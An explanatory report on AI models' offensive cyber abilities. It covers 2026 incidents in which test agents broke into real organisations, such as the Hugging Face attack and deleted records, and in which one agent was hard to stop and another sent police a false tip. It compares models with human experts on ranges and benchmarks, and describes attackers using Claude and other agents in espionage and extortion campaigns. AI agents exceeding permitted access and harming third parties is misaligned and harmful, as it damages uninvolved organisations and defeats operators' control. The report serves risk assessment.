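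AISI found no evidence that any of this caused harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI's monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that their failure depended on somebody being careful.

The test had faults. In some runs the instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the agents' behavior, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. Anthropic later reviewed the records and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).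 Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers was not enough to stop it.

Several other incidents came to light in the following months, most of them minor. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was supposed to practise tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam. The research group Transluce found that agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. It suspected OpenAI's agents but couldn't confirm this. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports two further OpenAI incidents, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

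Many more incidents may have occurred. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). Neither count measures damage, since an incident can be as small as one forbidden web request.

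### A warning, or badly run tests?

One view is that the developers ran their tests carelessly and were lucky that the losses were small. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the Hugging Face agent had not "gone rogue" and had simply cheated at the task it was given. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the agents appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Anthropic didn't check whether its test machines were online, OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding a compromised server, and AISI had no system for watching its agents as they worked. A properly isolated network would have prevented the break-ins.

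Others see the incidents as a warning about what the models can now do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, said that OpenAI's testing was normal and that people in the field had done the same for years, but that the models had since become capable enough for a mistake in a test to affect real systems. AISI similarly says that it had judged allowing internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough.

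Both views can be true. The agents reached real computers because the tests were badly designed, and this mattered because the models were capable. ChaosGPT also had open internet access but only managed to post two tweets.

Some commentators, according to Out-Law, more cynically suggest that the developers staged the incidents to show off their products. This is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, since the victim found and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew about it. The expense of the lawsuit also makes a publicity stunt less plausible.

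People also disagree about whether the models did what they were asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objects to Woodward's description because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI accepts that point in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

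Such agents could do more damage than they did in these incidents, where they were mostly just trying to get help with a test. The agents that had administrator access to Hugging Face used it to look for information about a scoring program. None of the agents encrypted a company's files or demanded a ransom, and only Opus 4.7 is known to have deleted a victim's records. The organisations running the agents also shut them down on discovering what was happening, whereas someone who had launched them to cause damage would have left them running.

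Nobody can scale these losses up into a forecast either. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, measures how often a model strayed into a real break-in during an exercise. It can't be used to estimate how often a model would succeed if its operator told it to attack a hospital. The agents also went after whatever was easy to enter, and the Hugging Face attack began with credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. Models' scores on cyber ranges are better evidence of how they would do against a well-defended target.

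The agents also had unusual advantages. OpenAI supplied the computing for tens of thousands of them, and its research model was never on sale. OpenAI's filters were off, and so were Anthropic's. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If they are right, a paying customer could not easily repeat any of this with a closed model without getting past the filters. Open-weight models have no such filters, but all the confirmed break-ins were carried out by closed models.

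## How do models compare with human experts at attacking networks?

Controlled tests allow a fairer comparison than the 2026 incidents, because testers can give every model the same target, estimate what a person would need to break into it, and repeat the attempt.

### Tasks graded by human experience

The simplest tests check one skill at a time. One common kind is the capture-the-flag task, which involves searching for a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's models were attempting this kind of task when they broke into real organisations. UK AISI has 96 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, and working out what a program does without its source code. It uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades those 70 by the experience they typically require.

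| Level | Typical background | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical job, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had in February.

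The grades describe who can usually solve a task. They don't measure how often an expert would succeed under the same limits, so 73 per cent could be better or worse than a good human score.

Breaking into a company also differs from solving separate puzzles because it may take dozens of steps across many machines. For example, a hypothetical agent that gets each of 32 steps right 97 per cent of the time and can't retry would finish only 38 per cent of its attacks. At 90 per cent per step, it would finish about 3 per cent. Real agents can retry failed steps, which helps them a lot, but small differences in reliability still matter over a long attack.

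### A simulated company network

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. It imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent starts with access to the network and a standard set of hacking tools, and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

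The later steps of the attack take longer and need more specialist knowledge than the early ones, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work. TechInformed explains that the attack begins with exploring the network and exploiting a website. The agent then has to steal passwords, move between machines, take programs apart, and tamper with the system that builds the company's software.

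| Model | Weights | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | closed | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | closed | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | open | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (July) | open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models as of July | closed | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

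The table has dashes in place of averages for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview because AISI published those averages as curves on a chart. The count for GPT-5.5 comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Results varied widely between attempts. Excluding its one complete attack, Kimi K3 averaged about 15 steps, and Mythos Preview averaged about 18 across its seven unfinished attempts. Both models tended to stall around the middle of the list, well short of the database. AISI can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

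Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons, so the difference between 3 and 6 complete attacks could easily be luck. There is better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was stronger. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

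Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

On a badly protected network, an attacker often needs only stolen passwords and old, well-known flaws. Better-protected targets require an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its maker never intended. Writing one for a modern browser is among the hardest jobs in the field.

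*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured this skill on 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The agent receives a description of the flaw, the source code and the fix, but no example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. Automatic checks record how many of 16 stages it reaches, from running the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). Google offers people a $10,000 reward for the first working exploit of this kind, so the task is close to paid expert work.

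In May 2026, eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code, and they crashed the program far more often on some types of flaw than on others. Of these, only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on one flaw, and it needed OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, the strongest US closed models achieved code execution on an average of 20 flaws. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On the overall score, which credits partial progress, the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent, Kimi K3 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 24.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide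 margin*.

UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the US models' outer safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Because it completed the attack on The Last Ones, the institutes concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone gives it access to the network.

The institutes ran fewer tests on Kimi K3 than on the other models because of how Moonshot hosted it, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come out and may have closed some of the gap. Its rank on a general index doesn't show whether it has, because Kimi K3 also did much better in general tests than in this assessment.

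The Decoder suggests a reason for that mismatch. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would contain little about writing exploits. The results are consistent with this explanation, but also with Moonshot having trained the model less on security work.

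### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached the "High" level for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September.

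A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Zero-days are flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed. The second is to invent a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack, given only a general goal.

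OpenAI first ran ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100 per cent, but the score uses the best of five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have read about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it remembered from the following year. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra achieved code execution much more often than Sol on this test too, and that it also found and used two zero-days.

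The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to take the browser over. They watched for safety problems but could not offer ideas or tell it where to look. Astra could split the work among up to 64 further agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the normal public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took under 12 hours to find flaws in a well-protected operating system and use one to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

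An outside test had more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, gave Astra and Sol 226 tasks on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* sorts the tasks by how difficult the company expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
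| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 tasks and Sol solved 34. Both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so Irregular did not predict very well which tasks would be difficult for a model. Astra found zero-days in a popular database system and a modern mobile phone, but it solved none of the seven elite tasks. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

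That seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser result, but the two tests differed in several ways. When Astra attacked a browser for Irregular, the sandbox was off. Had it been on, the exploit would have needed a second flaw to escape it. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, dozens of helpers and 41 hours. Both results can be right if Astra can defeat some strong defences in favourable conditions, but not reliably.

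The "Critical" label is OpenAI's own judgement, and the public evidence mainly supports the condition about zero-days. Two laboratory successes and Irregular's results do not clearly satisfy the condition about "many" well-protected systems. But OpenAI had reasons to avoid the label, which required it to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

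### Ten professionals and an AI agent on the same network

Few experiments have tested people and models on the same target. The best is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, late 2025). The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines and was in use by staff and students. Each professional had a student-level account and agreed to spend at least ten hours on the job.

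The researchers gave the same job to several existing agents and to their own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises others that work in parallel, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran it once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They scored each confirmed weakness by the skill needed to find and exploit it and the damage it could do, then ranked all participants by total score.

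| Place (of 15) | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | about $60 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | – |
| 13 | Lowest-ranked professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 |

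The $60 an hour is a typical wage for the profession, not what these ten professionals earned. ARTEMIS's second place and its $18 an hour come from different versions, though people often quote them together. The version that placed second beat nine of the ten professionals and cost about as much as one of them, while the $18 version beat five.

The agents' main weakness was false alarms. Eight of the professionals submitted only valid findings, and the other two were right 75 and 83 per cent of the time. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the website had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen that at once. False alarms waste staff time at a company that pays for a security test. They may matter less to a criminal, since a password that doesn't work is usually easy to discard.

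ARTEMIS also struggled with anything that needed a mouse and a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of some Windows machines through a web page with a graphical remote console, and ARTEMIS missed it. But it broke into an old server that every professional had given up on because modern browsers couldn't open its login page. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could.

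The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about where to look for four weaknesses it had missed. With a strong enough hint, it found each of them at least once. It had the technical skill to exploit them but hadn't recognised where they were, which suggests that the same agent could do considerably more with an experienced person directing it.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited. Professional tests normally last one or two weeks, so ten hours may have favoured agents, which don't need time to settle in. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious activity they would otherwise have blocked. Only ten people took part, so a slightly different group could have changed ARTEMIS's rank by several places. The models tested are also old. All came out before Opus 4.5, which averaged about as many steps on The Last Ones as GLM-5.2.

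For the 2026 models, comparisons with human experts come mainly from companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their accounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But in curl, heavily checked software that programs use to transfer data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project already used.

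These are customers' impressions, and the companies also spent far more than before on searching for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that older models were already good at finding flaws. The curl result fits this, because curl may have had very few flaws left to find.

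### Where the scores may mislead

The Last Ones has no defenders. A real company might have staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks suspicious programs, and an agent that sets off an alarm could lose its access within minutes. On the range, an agent can set off any number of alarms without consequence. It also starts inside the network, and AISI built the range so that a path to the database exists. A real network may have no such path, or the attacker may have to search through thousands of secure machines to find it.

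Agents used to fail at that search. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) found that adding machines with no weaknesses made agents perform significantly worse, and that none could get past properly guarded systems. A more recent experiment tested 19 open and closed models on 300 servers, each running one vulnerable service alongside either one or three secure ones. The agents received only the server's address and general-purpose tools. The weakest model broke into 10.7 per cent of the servers and the strongest into 69.3 per cent. The best agents can now do some of this searching themselves, though finding one weak service out of four is much easier than finding one weak machine out of 8,000.

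There is little public evidence about how well models avoid detection, which The Last Ones doesn't measure. In Irregular's short tasks, Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of its attempts at evasion, compared with 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra was much better than the older model, Sol, at breaking in, but hardly any better at evasion, where Sol scored 51 per cent. Being noticed would matter to an attacker who needs weeks inside a network, though perhaps not to one who only wants to do damage quickly.

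The limit on tokens also makes models look weaker in tests than they are. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance rose log-linearly with the amount of computing, so each doubling added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

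The harness also affects how well a model does. In the university experiment, GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in a third harness, CyAgent. On a set of short puzzles, however, it scored 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a difference the researchers put down to chance. A good harness apparently helps most with long, messy jobs, which are also the closest to a real attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with a lot of money and a particular target would make that effort.

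The tests also go out of date quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI plans to add monitoring and live responses to its ranges, partly because results on undefended ranges can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

### Which human attackers do they resemble?

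RAND's five classes of attacker, from hobbyists (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5), provide a rough way to compare the scores with human attackers. Matching a score to a class takes judgement, because the classes depend on staff, money and infrastructure as well as skill.

Kimi K3 looks most like an unreliable professional hacker working alone (OC2). It completed one in ten attempts at a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and it couldn't write a complete exploit for Chrome's V8 even when given the fix. That may be enough against a small firm with old software and no security staff, particularly since the operator can rerun it after each failure. GLM-5.2 is weaker over long attacks, but it matches closed models newer than those that beat nine professionals in ARTEMIS, so with a good harness it could probably do much of an ordinary security tester's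 work.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are closer to a dependable OC2 attacker. Mythos Preview could also write browser exploits for almost half the known flaws in ExploitBench, a skill most lone professionals lack. An OC3 crime syndicate would normally need to hire a specialist for that.

GPT-6 Astra's ability to find and exploit new flaws would be valuable even to a state agency, which puts it at OC3 or OC4 for that skill. It is harder to rate as a complete attacker. In an OC4 operation, 100 specialists work for a year and spend much of their effort staying hidden and keeping access. Astra's longest published success took 41 hours in a laboratory, with the source code supplied and nobody trying to stop it.

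## How much of a real attack can a model do for a human operator?

Most real attackers who use a model stay involved in the attack. In the best-documented campaigns of 2025 and 2026, people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results, while models did varying shares of the work in between.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

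The operators had built a harness that split each attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. An operator entered a target, and the copies mapped its network, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs that security testers use.

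Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve a break-in, allow the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes.

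Those minutes don't include the time spent building the harness. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the system. The operators mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

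The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The spying may have continued without Claude, because the group seems to have passed its access to other teams. Anthropic didn't name the victims or estimate the damage.

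The campaign was part of a quick change in how attackers used the company's models. Klein said that in March 2025 they were copying text out of chat windows to build malware. By the summer, someone had used Claude Code for the large extortion operation described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), but people still directed that attack closely.

### Is Anthropic's account reliable?

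Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems, and said that existing security products could detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that favour their own companies, were manipulating him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

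Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, objected more specifically that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks the model had sped up, which ones standard tools would have done anyway, or how often people had intervened. This is a serious problem for the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which Anthropic based on the number, speed and pattern of requests without defining a unit of work. A scan of a thousand machines can count as a thousand operations, though an ordinary program can do it in minutes. The figure probably means that Claude did most of the steps, but not necessarily most of the difficult work.

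Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, since the company could watch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, but nobody has produced evidence for that.

The marketing theory has become less convincing because other companies have since found similar attacks in their own evidence. For example, Trend Micro (2026) used leaked conversations to study a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 with help from an AI agent. But the press did exaggerate the Claude campaign. Even CyberScoop, in a generally sceptical article, reported that 30 organisations were breached, when 30 was the number targeted.

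### Four days in Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had attacked an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. The agents ran on Hermes and OpenClaw, two free harnesses not designed for hacking.

The operation lasted about four days in early July. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the attack came in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets or techniques. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Of the 85 accounts, 84 also gave access to internal systems without a further check. The agents relied on known types of weakness, such as predictable passwords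 and test features left open.

When one approach failed, another agent searched the internet for alternatives. The software estimated each plan's chance of success and put more effort into the promising ones. Agents also checked one another's findings and discarded seven false alarms, but nobody has published how many errors they missed. GTG-1002 had needed people to do this checking ten months earlier.

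SecureWorld and others describe the operation as built from open-source models, but Dream's researchers couldn't identify the model, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the attack (2026). Both harnesses can run many different models, so the one used may have been closed. The attack therefore isn't evidence of what an open-weight model can do.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described the operation as a "hybrid" of manual hacking and help from agents such as OpenClaw, so it was also not clearly autonomous, despite the headlines. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* (2026), Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep said "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

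Most of the detail comes from Dream, which sells its services to governments and has an interest in alarming them. It declined to show Reuters the data. The ministry independently confirmed the attack and the use of agents, but not Dream's figures. Reports differ on how far the agents got. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that they moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, while SecureWorld reports only that they scanned these organisations for weaknesses.

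The ministry began sending warnings on 20 July, after the four-day operation had ended, and says the affected agencies have since dealt with the intrusion. Dream thinks the operator was probably a Chinese speaker but hasn't blamed a particular state or group. The theft is at most a mild case of level 2 on the damage scale.

Someone used Hermes in a similar way against Thailand's Ministry of Finance that month. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, reports that the agent ran without asking for approval and did most of the work in the attack. This is also a vendor's account.

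### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the clearest case of a model helping a mediocre hacker. The attacker was a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a very small group, with low-to-medium technical skill. In under six weeks from 11 January, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, which control traffic between a private network and the internet, in over 55 countries. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, so the attacker didn't need to exploit any flaw in their software.

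Models from at least two companies wrote the attacker's tools and planned the attacks. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. Unlike GTG-1002's operators, this attacker carried out much of the attack, following the models' instructions.

The attacker entered several organisations' internal networks, stole complete databases of login details and targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often target backups too, because a company with good backups has less reason to pay a ransom. AWS didn't report that the attacker had deployed ransomware. It shared what it knew with other companies and believes this made the operation less effective, but it announced no arrest.

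The attacker's notes record repeated failures against all but the simplest targets. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. When a target had better defences, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

Six hundred devices is not many by historical standards. Mirai infected about a hundred times as many in less than a day, without AI. But Mirai mostly used its devices to flood targets with traffic, while each of these firewalls could be a way into an organisation's network. AWS thinks the campaign would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

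### Faster extortion and espionage

More capable criminals have used models to do greater damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied access tokens, which let a program into an account without a password. They took more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work.

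In another breach, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes, though Anthropic doesn't say that they demonstrated it.

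The same report covers a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. Agents watched for security products that detected the group's malware, then changed and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer detected it. The human operator mainly adjusted the instructions for these automated jobs. The stolen data included more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority and the software development kit for a drone vision system.

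Anthropic says it disrupted both operations and warns that such cases aren't typical. Anthropic (2026) separately studied 832 accounts it had banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware and only 6.5 per cent had used it to move through a network after breaking in, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

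### What the operators still supplied

The operators chose the purpose of each attack. Even the FortiGate attacker, who took whatever the scans turned up, chose to look for badly protected firewalls. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that an agent can map 21 systems but can't know which matter to the organisation. His claim may be too strong, since Claude sorted GTG-1002's stolen data by intelligence value, but a person still approved the final selection.

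Technical skill also made a large difference. Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied records of attackers' conversations with AI models and found that novices got limited results while experts built "astonishing capabilities". One person who knew little about programming, but already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to write a working tool for denial-of-service attacks. But the attacker couldn't fix the tool without the model, which increasingly objected. Another person, who knew a lot about bulk email but little about programming, had a model build a mailing system. Much of the recorded work was fixing problems that the model's earlier changes had caused.

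Anthropic goes further and claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The FortiGate case only partly supports this. The models let an unskilled attacker work at the scale of a larger team, but the attacker failed against well-protected machines. GTG-1002 and the Russian group achieved more with their agents, probably because they knew how to design the software around them and could recognise a bad result.

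Criminals also have to turn stolen data into money. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen card records and used a model to work on the shop's software. But these campaigns provide no evidence that a model can launder the proceeds, which even Conti found difficult.

Espionage also requires patience. GTG-1002's agents could resume work over several days, but the group relied on other teams to use its access over a longer period.

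### More attackers, or worse attacks?

Lone criminals probably gain the most from a model's help. Klein estimated that Claude replaced a team of about ten, which would cost about $18,000 a month at Conti's average monthly wage of about $1,800. Skilled intruders probably cost more, but a rich gang or a state could already afford them. A lone criminal often couldn't, and might not know ten people willing to do the work.

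So far, models seem mainly to have helped more people carry out more attacks on more targets. None of these campaigns caused losses close to NotPetya's billions of dollars. The ShinyHunters breaches might reach level 3 if the losses of every affected customer were included, but attackers were reaching many companies through one supplier long before they had models, as NotPetya did through an accounting program.

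Some evidence suggests that models also make the worst attacks worse. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If those flaws were real, the students were doing work that a crime syndicate would normally have to hire specialists to do. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, which would leave a security team little time to respond.

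The known cases probably understate what a careful attacker could do, because a careful attacker might never appear in a report. Amazon's attacker, the Taiwan operators and the Thailand operators all left their files where outsiders could find them, and GTG-1002 used a model whose developer was monitoring its use.

All these campaigns also began before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The FortiGate attacker repeatedly gave up when a target had installed security updates. Getting past those updates may require finding a new flaw, which Astra does much better than earlier models.

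## What does an unlimited budget add?

The FortiGate attacker usually moved on when a target resisted. Someone with unlimited money could keep trying by letting one agent run for days, restarting the attack after every failure, or running hundreds of agents at once. Researchers have carefully measured what extra tokens add to an attack, but not what chips, hired people or stolen passwords add.

### Longer runs

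According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit adds about as much success as the one before, both on AISI's narrow hacking tasks and on its cyber ranges. The first few doublings are therefore cheap and the later ones very expensive, since ten doublings multiply the cost by 1,024. About 8 per cent of the narrow tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

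AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect in human working time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models were 80 per cent reliable on tasks that take an expert roughly two hours. With 50 million, that rose to roughly 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In general, an agent needs millions of tokens to do an hour of expert work and billions to do a week of it.

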